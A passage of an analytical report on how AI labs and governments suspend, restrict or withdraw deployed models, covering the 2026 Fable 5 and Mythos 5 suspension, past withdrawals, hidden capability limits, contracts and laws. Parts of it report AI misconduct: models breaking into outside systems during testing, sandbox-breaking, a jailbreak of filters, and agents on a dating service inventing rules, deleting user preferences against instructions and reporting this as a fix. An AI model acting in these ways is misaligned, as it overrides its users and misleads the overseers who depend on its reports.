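The order covered every foreign national, so it treated a British researcher the same as a Chinese intelligence officer. Anthropic already barred access from China, so many of the people newly excluded were in allied countries. Even some supporters of export controls found this strange. In The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation calls the order "not well thought-out" and says it stopped Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing their research.

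The wording would also have excluded the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. If it did, the government made it harder for one of the best-informed outside bodies to help determine whether the model was dangerous.

Allies waited longer to regain access to Mythos 5. By 30 June, Anthropic had restored it only to a set of US organisations and was still discussing access for international partners with the government. Herrera and Nolan report that foreign governments and businesses had been asking for Mythos since April to secure their own software.

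The suspension also revived a political argument about dependence on American technology. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* describes doubts among US allies about whether they can rely on models that Washington may cut off. *Between outrage and political pressure*, an article on the German site it-daily, reports many political and industry reactions across Europe. At a G7 summit on 17 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. These reactions don't establish that any government changed its plans or switched suppliers because of the order.

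An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) thought foreign customers might gradually move to their own countries' products, but saw no real European competitor to the American models. China has competitive models. If European companies moved to Chinese systems in response, an order intended to protect American security could reduce American influence over how those companies use AI.

Other labs noticed the order too. A person familiar with it told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime" because no company would now want to defy the White House. OpenAI showed the government its GPT-5.6 models before releasing them widely in July. DeepLearning.AI describes this as a government requirement. Early testing can catch dangers before anyone depends on a model. But companies may have learned that reporting a flaw in a competitor's model can get that model taken off the market, and labs may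 become less willing to share their models with outside testers.

### When developers acted on their own

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenager, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users quickly got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, partly by exploiting its tendency to repeat what they wrote, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The company apologised and said it had failed to prepare for a coordinated attack. A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing, then took it down permanently after it began posting nonsense. A developer therefore also has to make sure a withdrawn system stays off.

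On 15 November 2022 Meta put online a demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and reference works to help researchers summarise and write about science. Scientists soon showed that it produced false but authoritative-sounding text, including references to papers that did not exist. Meta took the demonstration down after two days but left the model's weights available for researchers. Removing the easiest form of access was enough to stop casual users from mistaking false answers for science. It would not have been enough for a model that could help design a pathogen, because people could still have obtained the weights and run the model themselves.

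OpenAI's reversal of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 affected far more people. The company finished releasing the update to ChatGPT on 25 April, and users soon noticed that the model praised bad ideas and encouraged harmful impulses. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Users needed no notice because ChatGPT kept working throughout, and most of them already knew the restored version.

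OpenAI later acknowledged that some of its testers had felt something was off before the release. It had gone ahead because its other evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the update. A lab under pressure to release a model may similarly discount experts' vague worries about catastrophic risk when the measurements look fine. OpenAI's users supplied the missing evidence within two days, but a lab can't wait for the public to discover that its model helps people make weapons.

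| Case | Who decided | Reason | Notice | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Microsoft | Offensive posts | None | Permanent, apart from an accidental return | Microsoft abandoned the bot |
| Galactica demonstration, 2022 | Meta | False and misleading answers | None | Permanent | Weights stayed available |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI | Excessive flattery | None | Permanent for the update | Previous version returned in about a day |
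| Fable 5, 2026 | US government, which barred foreigners; Anthropic, which suspended everyone | Reported jailbreak and national security | About an hour | 19 days | Returned with a stricter filter |
| Mythos 5, 2026 | The same | National security | About an hour | 14 days for some US organisations | Returned in stages |

Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI had much easier decisions than a lab would face if it suspected a catastrophic risk. Their models' bad answers were public, and anyone could recognise them without lab tests or classified information. Few people relied on Tay or Galactica, and ChatGPT users had a ready replacement. The companies also had a commercial reason to act quickly, since each day of bad answers embarrassed them further. By contrast, a suspected catastrophic risk may be invisible to customers who are happy with the product, so a lab can keep earning money from the model until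 something goes wrong.

### Has a lab withdrawn a widely used model over catastrophic risk?

No lab is publicly known to have withdrawn a model at short notice because it suspected catastrophic risk. A lab may have quietly cut off a few customers or switched off a little-used model, but withdrawing a widely used one would be hard to hide. The closest examples from 2026 are decisions that labs made before release.

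CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The concern was that the model might act without authorisation. Two days after that news, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon only to a limited group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In late November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed training its next one by six weeks. Amodei described the training delay as a precaution rather than a response to a particular danger, and said that holding models back had led to "costly delays".

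These decisions suggest that labs will sometimes give up revenue for safety. They are weaker evidence that labs would withdraw a released model, because withdrawal breaks products that already work, whereas a delay disappoints people who were waiting for one. A lab that withdraws a model also has to admit that it was wrong to release it, or at least that something important has changed.

In 2026, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* listed incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' systems. All four companies traced their incidents to testing, where the models often had fewer safeguards than the products on sale. The list includes OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but no withdrawal of a public model.

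No lab has used the exception, and there are at least three possible explanations. Perhaps no model on sale has yet been dangerous enough. Labs may instead have dealt with serious problems by improving filters and closing accounts, which would usually be better than withdrawing a model from everyone. The worrying explanation is that a lab had good reason to withdraw a model but kept it running because of the cost. Outsiders can't distinguish between these explanations from the public record, since labs rarely publish the jailbreaks they judge too minor to act on.

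Anthropic's refusal on 12 June is the closest thing to a test of a lab's own judgment. Officials asked it to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and it decided that the evidence was too weak. Information made public since then mostly supports that decision. But refusing was also in Anthropic's commercial interest, so the case doesn't show whether the company would have withdrawn the model if its tests had supported the officials' concern.

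## Can a lab restrict a model instead of switching it off, and must it say so?

A lab that suspects a danger can often limit the model instead of withdrawing it, so most customers keep a working product. O'Brien and colleagues sort a lab's options into five kinds: limits on who may use the model, how often they may use it, what it can do, and what they may use it for, plus full shutdown. A lab can combine them. The speeds in the table are rough estimates for a lab that built the necessary tools before the emergency.

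| Response | Danger it suits | Speed | Whom it hurts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | A few known misusers | Minutes for one account; weeks to vet a group | People blocked by mistake or missing from an approved list | Misusers open new accounts or steal approved ones |
| Limits on frequency | Harm that takes many requests, such as mass phishing | Minutes | Heavy users | One answer may be enough, or misusers may spread requests over many accounts |
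| Limits on capabilities | Dangerous answers on a recognisable subject | Hours for a simple filter; weeks for retraining | Researchers and defenders who work on that subject | Misusers reword their requests |
| Limits on uses | Mistakes in high-stakes work, or a model acting through other software | Minutes to cut off a tool; longer to enforce a ban | Businesses built around the banned use | Customers hide what they are doing |
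| Shutdown | A widespread danger that the lab can't separate from ordinary use | Minutes | Everyone | Other models or stolen copies give the same help |

### Limits on users and frequency

Closing an account is usually enough when the lab knows who is misusing the model. The lab can identify its own paying customers fairly easily. People who use the model through another company's product are harder to identify, because the lab may see only that company's account. To stop one of them, the lab has to get the company's help or cut off all of the company's users.

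A lab can also approve certain customers and block everyone else. Anthropic does this permanently for its models' strongest cyber and biology abilities. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations can apply for Mythos through one vetting programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, while everyone else gets Fable. Vetting is hard to do quickly, so a lab that starts only when a danger appears will leave hospitals and security teams waiting. Vetting also does little to stop a model that causes harm by itself, since the model could do so while working for an approved customer.

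O'Brien and colleagues illustrate frequency limits with an invented case. A company raises the number of requests that customers can send each hour, and developers start building agents, programs that use the model to work through long tasks with little supervision. Some people use agents to destabilise a small country's government, and others use them to steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company brings back the old limit for everyone except approved customers in fields such as emergency services and energy. It also contacts other safety-critical customers to discuss fallbacks. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding other protections.

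The limit works in this case because both campaigns need many requests. It would hardly slow down someone who needs one good answer about a pathogen. It is close to a shutdown for developers who built products around the higher limit, because under the old limit agents used up their allowance within minutes and then stopped for the rest of the hour.

### Limits on capabilities and uses

A capability limit blocks dangerous answers for every user. The lab can filter answers, reduce the amount of text the model can consider at once, or stop customers from training it further. It can also train the model to avoid a subject. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that training with human feedback, a common method, steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them. A jailbreak may still get the model to produce them.

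Anthropic now uses an option that their list doesn't include, which is to send blocked requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which covers the models' tests and safeguards, describes filters that look for requests on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects. In Anthropic's apps, a request that sets off a filter goes to the latest Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. Software that uses the API normally gets a refusal and the category of reason for it, unless its developer has turned on the fallback. Chat users therefore get a somewhat weaker answer, while a product whose developer hasn't prepared for refusals may stop working for that request.

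Rerouting requests to a weaker model can remove much of a model's dangerous ability without changing the rest of the product. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at tasks such as writing exploits. Fable 5 did only about as well as Opus 4.8, because the filters sent its cyber tasks to Opus 4.8. Rerouting fails if the weaker model can give the same dangerous help, as Anthropic found with the examples in the Amazon report.

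Restrictions mostly burden people whose harmless work resembles dangerous work. Anthropic acknowledged that it had favoured broad filters over precise ones so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. If the new safeguards are just as robust, as Anthropic says, more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks were probably unnecessary.

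A lab can enforce limits on uses only if it knows what its customers do. A ban on medical work would suit a model that had started making dangerous mistakes about drug doses, but it would disrupt the hospitals that rely most on the model, and some might ignore it. Cutting off tools such as web browsing is quicker and easier to enforce. It suits a model that is attacking other systems without being asked to, though it also breaks every product that needs those tools.

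A lab can soften a restriction by offering the model in a narrower product. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's enterprise customers who haven't joined the cybersecurity vetting programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws and tracks repairs. This gives them help with defence, presumably without open-ended access to the model.

### Should approved customers stay connected?

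Shutdown, the last of the five kinds, covers several actions. A lab can take the model off the market, which stops customers from misusing it, or cut the power to the computers that run it, which makes more sense if the model itself is out of control. It can also promise not to bring the model back until independent reviewers approve. Finally, it can destroy the model, but this is a poor response to a mere suspicion because it can't be undone if the alarm proves false.

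In O'Brien and colleagues' earlier case, where a company's filters fail after another company's model leaks, the company first tries milder measures than a full shutdown. Its monitoring automatically removes users who seem to be attacking the filters, but many attacks go undetected. It then considers a partial shutdown that would let approved customers and the testers who look for weaknesses keep access.

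The company rejects this plan because attackers could use the leaked model to hack into the approved accounts. When it cuts off everyone, it prioritises moving safety-critical customers to weaker systems or human staff. It also warns other companies, since the leaked model might defeat their filters too. Later it gets a copy of the leaked model, uses it to train better defences, tests them and restores service.

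Whether the company was right depends on how much of the misuse would move to approved accounts. Suppose a lab faces the catastrophe from the earlier worked example but is certain the danger is real. The expected harm is $10 million a day, or $30 million over a three-day shutdown. If the shutdown costs users $3 million and approved customers bear half of that, keeping them connected saves $1.5 million. That is worthwhile only if less than 5% of the misuse would move to their accounts.

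A lab can reduce that share by requiring physical security keys and accepting requests only from networks it knows. This is practical for 20 hospitals but much harder for 20,000 companies. Hospitals also have a stronger claim than banks to stay connected, because people may die if a hospital loses the model. The invented company might have decided differently if it had protected a short list of such customers in advance.

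Stolen accounts were also a risk in June 2026, when the US government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again before the public got Fable 5 back. Anyone who stole a Mythos account would have faced fewer safeguards than a Fable user.

### Holding a model back

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which CBS News reported, falls outside the five kinds because they all apply to models already in use. No existing users lost access, and no notice period applied. Acting on doubts is therefore much less disruptive before release.

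However, some dangers appear only after release. O'Brien and colleagues mention risks that tests miss and risks that arise when people make a model more capable, for example by connecting it to new tools. Holding a model back also doesn't prevent harm during the lab's own testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### The hidden limit in Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, users could see when its cyber and biology filters blocked them, but they could not see a limit on work related to building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many computers. According to the original system card passage, which Willison (2026) quoted on his blog before Anthropic replaced it, Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well than it could, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

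The passage listed three ways Anthropic could do this: changing the user's prompt before the model received it, adjusting the model's internal calculations to steer its answer, and using a version with a little extra training. A developer might ask for help with a training system, get code that looked fine, and never learn that Fable 5 could have written something better.

Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers whose AI systems might be as risky as its own but less well protected, though it admitted it was unsure how serious this risk was. It also said its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so the limit served its business as well as its safety aims. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

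Anthropic described the limit on page 13 of the 319-page system card, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* notes. But it did not tell users whether the limit had affected a particular answer.

Many researchers were furious. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the covert approach "shockingly hostile", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic admits "wrong tradeoff" after invisibly throttling rival AI researchers*. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, said it was "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work so underhandedly. Others objected to the limit itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would increase its power over everyone else by using its best model for frontier research while hindering theirs. Researchers quoted in WIRED's *Anthropic Walks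 Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* feared that only a handful of labs would be able to do advanced AI research.

Howard's objection applies equally to a limit that users can see. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by contrast, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic had legitimate reasons to stop others from building frontier models with Fable 5, even if some were commercial, but that hiding the limit was a serious mistake.

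Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours, before the government's order took the model offline for unrelated reasons. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and kept the limit but made it visible. Requests about frontier model development now went to an Opus model with a notice, or came back to the developer's software with a stated reason. Anthropic also warned that it might block more harmless requests while it refined the filters.

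### The "sabotage" complaints of November 2026

In late November, developers began to accuse Claude of secretly damaging their machine-learning work. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, quotes one of them, Pietro Schirano, a former Anthropic contractor, as saying that Claude tried to sabotage such research "at every stage". He said he now sent the work to other companies' models.

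Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn't Secretly Sabotaging Code* (2026) describes a comparison by an artist who posts as Astropulse. He built one image model with Claude's help and another with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Claude's version still produced broken pixel art after 24,000 training steps, while Neon's produced clean images after 4,000. He also said Claude had ignored his instructions and built something different from what it described. The comparison doesn't show that the poor result was deliberate, since Neon may have been better at the task or Claude may have made an early mistake that spoiled the rest.

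The most detailed complaint came from Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating service Keeper. He asked Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged his company's code, and Neon reported that Claude had added rules to ignore members' preferences about skin tone. This was a leading question, and a model may report sabotage because it was asked to look for it. Kozloski then published a timeline based on work logs, staff messages and code history, again summarised by Neon.

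By his account, a manager told Claude in October to keep every preference about looks unless it made the matching less accurate. Claude agreed, but one of the agents helping it labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside, and another did the same with skin tone. Claude later told an engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay. Within hours another agent deleted them, and Claude reported the change as a fix. Keeper says about 6.5% of members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

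If this timeline is accurate, Claude disobeyed its instructions and misinformed the staff about it. That would be a serious fault whatever the cause. But it wouldn't show that Anthropic had planned the change, and a dating service has little to do with Anthropic's limits on frontier AI research. The rule also deleted preferences that mentioned freckles, which Keeper's model didn't track, so at least part of the damage looks more like clumsy programming than ideology.

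Anthropic denied the accusations. Its spokesperson, Edwin Wee Arbus, wrote that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work", and blamed some of the reports on "overcaution", in which Claude makes rules for itself during a long task and follows them too rigidly. Clubic's *Claude saboterait-il volontairement certaines tâches* reports that Anthropic had noticed the same problem in its own work, especially with Opus 5.5. Arbus also told Schirano that the company did not degrade answers about AI research when serving them. But it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training, which left the model about as capable as Opus 5.5.

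The denial matches what Anthropic had already promised. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in the September system card for Opus 5.5 that the model's safeguards would not covertly alter answers, and promised on a support page to notify users whenever another model replied. Wright found it unclear whether the complaints were related to these safeguards. Schirano said Claude admitted its mistakes when challenged, but this is weak evidence of sabotage. Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, told critics not to read too much into such confessions, because models give in easily under pressure even when their decisions were sound.

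Anthropic has admitted planning the hidden limit in June and weakening some of Fable 5.2's skills in training. Nobody has shown that it used another hidden limit in November, but outsiders would struggle to rule one out. A fair test would give Fable 5.2 and a rival model many tasks of similar difficulty, some in AI research and some in other fields, and the graders wouldn't know which model did the work. Even if Fable 5.2 did badly only on AI research, the weakness could come from the training that Anthropic has acknowledged.

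### The case for secrecy

Keeping a restriction secret can give some protection against misuse. Someone who sees a notice whenever a filter acts can keep rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. If the answers just get worse, they can't easily tell whether a filter has acted or the model has reached the limit of its ability. A would-be poisoner might waste months on a recipe that doesn't work, whereas an open refusal might send them straight to another model.

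But hiding a restriction works least well against the most capable misusers, who can run the model's code to see whether it works or ask questions they already know the answers to. Secrecy would be more useful in biology, where answers are slow and difficult to test. Yet Anthropic showed users its biology limits and hid its limit on AI research, where engineers can often measure the quality of the work. Its published policy had also given every competitor reason to expect weakened answers.

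Filters also make mistakes, and honest users can't correct them if the filter is hidden. Suppose a filter weakens 3,000 of 10 million answers (0.03%), and 100 of those go to dangerous people. The other 2,900 go to people who have done nothing wrong. If these users see a notice, they can rephrase the request, complain or use another model. Without a notice, a student may abandon a good idea because a weakened answer made the experiment fail, and an engineer may put faulty code into a product that other people depend on. For these users, a hidden restriction can be worse than a shutdown, because after a shutdown they know they need a fallback.

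Hidden limits can also mislead safety testers. Under the original policy, someone testing Fable 5's skill at AI research might have been given weakened answers and concluded that the underlying model was less capable than it was. If someone then found a way around the limit, the danger would be greater than the tester expected.

Once a company has planned to weaken answers secretly, its customers also have reason to suspect every bad answer. Arbus complained in November that people were sharing screenshots of the outdated Fable 5 system card. No one can tell how much the June policy contributed to the later accusations, but it made Anthropic's denial harder to believe.

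### What a lab should disclose

A lab can tell users that a limit exists, and when it has affected them, without revealing how it works.

| What the lab discloses | How it helps an honest user | How it helps a misuser |
|---|---|---|
| There is a limit on a subject | They can choose another model before starting | Very little |
| The limit affected this request | They can rephrase, complain or use a fallback | They can test which wordings get through |
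| How the filter recognises requests | Very little | They can design requests to avoid it |

Labs should normally disclose that a limit exists but keep the details of the filter secret. Notifying users about each affected request is a harder case, because the notice helps attackers as well as honest users. A lab can make the notice less useful to attackers by naming only a broad category, such as cybersecurity, as Anthropic's API does. It can also detect attackers who test the filter, since few honest users send a hundred slightly different versions of a blocked request. On balance, the notice is worth giving, because honest users can't protect themselves without it and the lab has other ways to catch people who probe the filter.

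The same approach works in an emergency. A lab that blocks a new jailbreak overnight can announce that some cyber requests will go to a weaker model until further notice, without describing the jailbreak. Developers can then check their products the same morning instead of spending days looking for a fault in their own code.

When a lab weakens a skill in training, no filter triggers a notice, so the lab has to tell customers about the limit before they choose the model. A developer who writes the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently would want to know that Fable 5.2 is weaker at this than it might have been. The lab should put this in the release announcement and the developer documentation, because few customers will read page 13 of a 319-page report.

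Secrecy is easier to defend when it concerns one account. If a lab has strong evidence that a user is planning an attack, it might briefly keep the account open and give useless answers while investigators identify them. Telling the suspect would defeat the purpose. The lab could still record its reasons and show them to an outside reviewer afterwards, and a mistake would harm one customer instead of everyone who asks about the same subject.

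## What do contracts, safety policies and laws already allow or require?

To withdraw or restrict a model suddenly, a lab needs the right to do so under its contracts. It may also have promised to do so in its safety policy, and a government may be able to force it. Contracts give labs wide discretion and customers little compensation. Most safety policies concern the release of new models. The European Union has a law specifically for taking general-purpose models off the market. In June 2026, the United States had no such law and used export controls instead.

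### Contracts with business customers

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let the company suspend any part of its service if it reasonably believes that there is "a risk to or attack on any of the Services", or that supplying the customer is illegal. It can also suspend customers who break its rules.

The wording about risk doesn't clearly cover a catastrophic danger. A model that helps someone make a pathogen endangers the public directly but Anthropic's service only indirectly. Anthropic could argue that a jailbreak is an attack on the service because it defeats the safeguards, and an arbitrator might well accept that. The argument is weaker if Anthropic discovers a dangerous ability in its own tests, without any attack.

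In June 2026, Anthropic clearly had legal grounds to cut off foreign customers. It is less clear that it had grounds to cut off a company with only American staff, since the order let Anthropic serve such a company. Anthropic could argue, though, that it had no way to tell which users were American.

Anthropic promises only "reasonable efforts" to give written notice of a suspension, and the loose wording could be read to allow notice after the problem is over. The terms exclude all liability for a suspension, including lost data and profits, and the suspension clause does not offer a refund. The contract lists the documents that form part of it, such as the usage policy and the price list, but does not name the *Model deprecations* page, so a customer may be unable to enforce that page's promise of 60 days' notice under the contract.

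OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 was narrower. It let OpenAI suspend a customer if the law required it, if the customer broke the agreement, or if suspension was necessary to prevent or end a "Security Emergency". The agreement defined this as use of the service by that customer or its users that could reasonably lead to harm or certain other problems. A hospital that uses a model to sort patients' messages creates no such emergency, even if the same model could help a stranger build a weapon. To cut the hospital off, OpenAI would have needed another basis, such as its general right to update the service.

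OpenAI also promised more care than Anthropic does. It would try to warn the customer, skip the warning only to the extent reasonably necessary, and tailor the suspension narrowly to the emergency. It would help restore access once the customer had fixed the problem, a condition that again assumes the customer caused it.

OpenAI replaced this agreement on 1 January 2026. *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in company terms, describes the last ground in the new version as preventing harm. A language model wrote the summary, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI has widened the clause.

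Under both versions, fees are non-refundable unless the law or the agreement provides otherwise, and customers generally can't claim for lost profits. The 2025 agreement let a customer leave if an update materially reduced what the service could do. But when a contract ended, the customer immediately owed any unpaid part of its minimum spending commitment, unless it had ended the contract for cause. A customer that had committed to spend $1 million and had paid $300,000 might lose the model, leave, and still owe $700,000. It could argue that losing the model was cause to end the contract, but the agreement leaves this unclear. The *Service Credit Terms* also let OpenAI suspend or end a customer's prepaid balance along with the customer's access, as far as the law permits.

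A customer might have a stronger claim under OpenAI's warranty. In the 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised that its services would match its public documentation in all material respects, and the notice periods on its *Deprecations* page are arguably part of that documentation. However, the page's safety exception would defeat the claim if OpenAI cut off access without notice because of a suspected catastrophic risk. If a government ordered the shutdown, OpenAI could also rely on a clause that excuses failures caused by "governmental action".

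Google Cloud's standard terms have allowed it to suspend a customer immediately to protect its services or other customers, or to comply with the law. In September, ConductAtlas (2026) recorded changes that also let Google suspend customers who seem unlikely to pay, and end the contract at once over a breach that the customer cannot repair. Both new powers concern the customer's conduct, so they do not expand Google's power to cut off customers who have done nothing wrong but use a dangerous model.

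Customers who want to contest a suspension face slow procedures. Anthropic requires 45 days of informal talks before arbitration, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement required 60. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 19 days, so a customer would still have been in talks when access was restored. Anthropic lets customers ask a court for an injunction, but a judge is unlikely to order a company to restore access to a model suspected of helping people make weapons.

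### Promises in the labs' safety policies

A frontier safety policy is an AI company's published account of how it tests models for severe risks and what it will do about them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 of these policies in December 2025. Under nine of them, the company would halt its plans to deploy a model if a dangerous capability appeared before adequate safeguards were ready.

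Safety policies often leave unclear whether their commitments cover a model already in use. In its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI says it does not "deploy" models with High capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. The more natural reading is that "deploy" means only the launch, since the sentence describes what OpenAI does before it makes a model available. On that reading, the commitment would not require OpenAI to withdraw a model after release. If deploying also includes continuing to answer requests, OpenAI would have to withdraw such a model whenever its safeguards failed badly enough.

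Anthropic's policy used to be clearer. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR's comparison covered, committed Anthropic to act if a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had. Anthropic would first try interim measures, such as blocking some answers or using a weaker model for some subjects. If those could not reduce the risk enough, it would "de-deploy" the model, replace it with a less capable one, and bring the original back once the safeguards were ready. But Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so customers can't assume that this commitment still holds.

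xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 also dealt with running systems. It listed steps that xAI might take against an imminent catastrophe, including temporarily shutting down a system if keeping it on would unjustifiably raise the danger. The list was of possible steps, so it left xAI free to choose a different response.

The EU's voluntary code of practice contains the firmest commitment. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to keep systemic risks at an acceptable level. If a model's risk rises above that level, even when the model is already in use, they must restrict, withdraw or recall it "as necessary", add safeguards and assess the risk again. The code's weakness is that each company defines the acceptable level and assesses the risk itself, although European officials can question both.

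A lab can usually rewrite its own safety policy, which makes the promises in it less reliable in a crisis, when keeping them would be hardest. California's SB 53 now gives these policies some legal force. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, in the words METR quotes, to "write, implement, comply with" it. A lab that promised to withdraw a model under certain conditions, then kept it running when those conditions were met, could face a fine. But the law lets a lab change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the risk of a fine gives labs a reason not to make such promises.

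### The EU's power to have a model withdrawn

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission the most direct legal power over models in use. Under Article 93, which has applied since 2 August 2026, the Commission may ask a provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act defines withdrawing an AI system as stopping further supply, and recalling one as taking back or disabling what customers already have. For a hosted model, the two are nearly the same because the provider controls every use.

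The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $70 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $2.1 billion, so few providers would treat the request as optional.

The Commission's AI Office would normally work through several steps:

- It learns of a danger from its own monitoring or from a panel of independent scientists, who can send it a formal alert about a particular model.
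- It asks the provider for documents and, if these are not enough, evaluates the model itself or appoints experts to do so. It can demand access through the API or to the source code.
- It may open a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer to reduce the risk. The Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.
- If the danger remains, it can require safeguards or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

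Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand safeguards against a systemic risk only if there is a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. The Act doesn't repeat this condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". In practice, the general rule that EU measures must be proportionate should fill this gap, because it would be hard to defend recalling a model on weaker evidence than is needed to demand a safeguard.

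Providers also get procedural rights taken from the EU's product safety rules. The Commission must give its reasons and normally allow at least ten working days for a response. In an urgent case it can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. This is close to an exception for catastrophic risk, with review afterwards. The provider can challenge a binding decision in the EU courts, but the model stays off in the meantime unless a judge orders otherwise.

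These rights belong to the provider. A hospital that depends on the model has no right to a hearing and isn't promised notice, and the Act doesn't require the Commission to arrange a fallback. The Commission could weigh the hospital's loss when it judges proportionality, but only if someone tells it about the hospital.

The procedure also looks slow for a jailbreak that is spreading online. An evaluation can take weeks, and evidence is still needed even when the urgency rule removes the wait for a hearing. A lab that already has the evidence can act much sooner on its own.

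### California and New York require plans and reports

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety plans, follow them, and report serious incidents. Neither law requires a developer to shut down a dangerous model or lets an official order a shutdown.

Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York sets a general deadline of 72 hours. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

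Even the reporting duty may apply too late to help with a shutdown decision. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly by harm that has already happened, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer in ways that clearly raise catastrophic risk. A jailbreak that works but has hurt nobody would probably not count, so on the public facts, Anthropic would not have had to report Amazon's technique.

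New York came closer to a shutdown rule with a bill its legislature passed in 2025, which would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature dropped that ban when they amended the act to follow California's approach. Under the ban, a court would have had to decide whether a lab "deploys" a model once or continuously, a question that OpenAI's framework also raises.

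### The full-shutdown duty in SB 1047

California's legislature had earlier passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. It would have required developers to build the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training any model that would cost more than $100 million to train and use very large amounts of computing power.

A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and every modified version, but only where the developer controlled them, which excluded copies that other people had downloaded. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed to be able to stop their customers' models, so they could have acted even if a developer refused.

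The bill would have let each developer set its own conditions for a full shutdown, but required the developer to describe them in detail in a safety protocol. It also would have prohibited making a model available if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have forced a shutdown in practice. The attorney general could have sued over a violation that threatened public safety, and a judge could have issued an injunction.

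When shutting a model down, the developer would have had to "take into account, as appropriate" the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, such as power, water or hospitals. Legislators rarely address the effects on users in a shutdown rule. The duty was weak, because the developer could consider the disruption and then shut the model down anyway. But it would have given developers a reason to find out in advance which customers ran essential services, since they couldn't consider a disruption they didn't know about.

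The bill did not require notice to users, a time limit or conditions for restoring access. It did require independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, which might have exposed a bad decision afterwards. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting. He did not reject the idea that a developer should be able to switch off its model.

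### The export controls of June 2026

The law firm Greenberg Traurig says the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm doesn't identify the statute or regulation behind the order, but the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export sensitive goods, software or technology.

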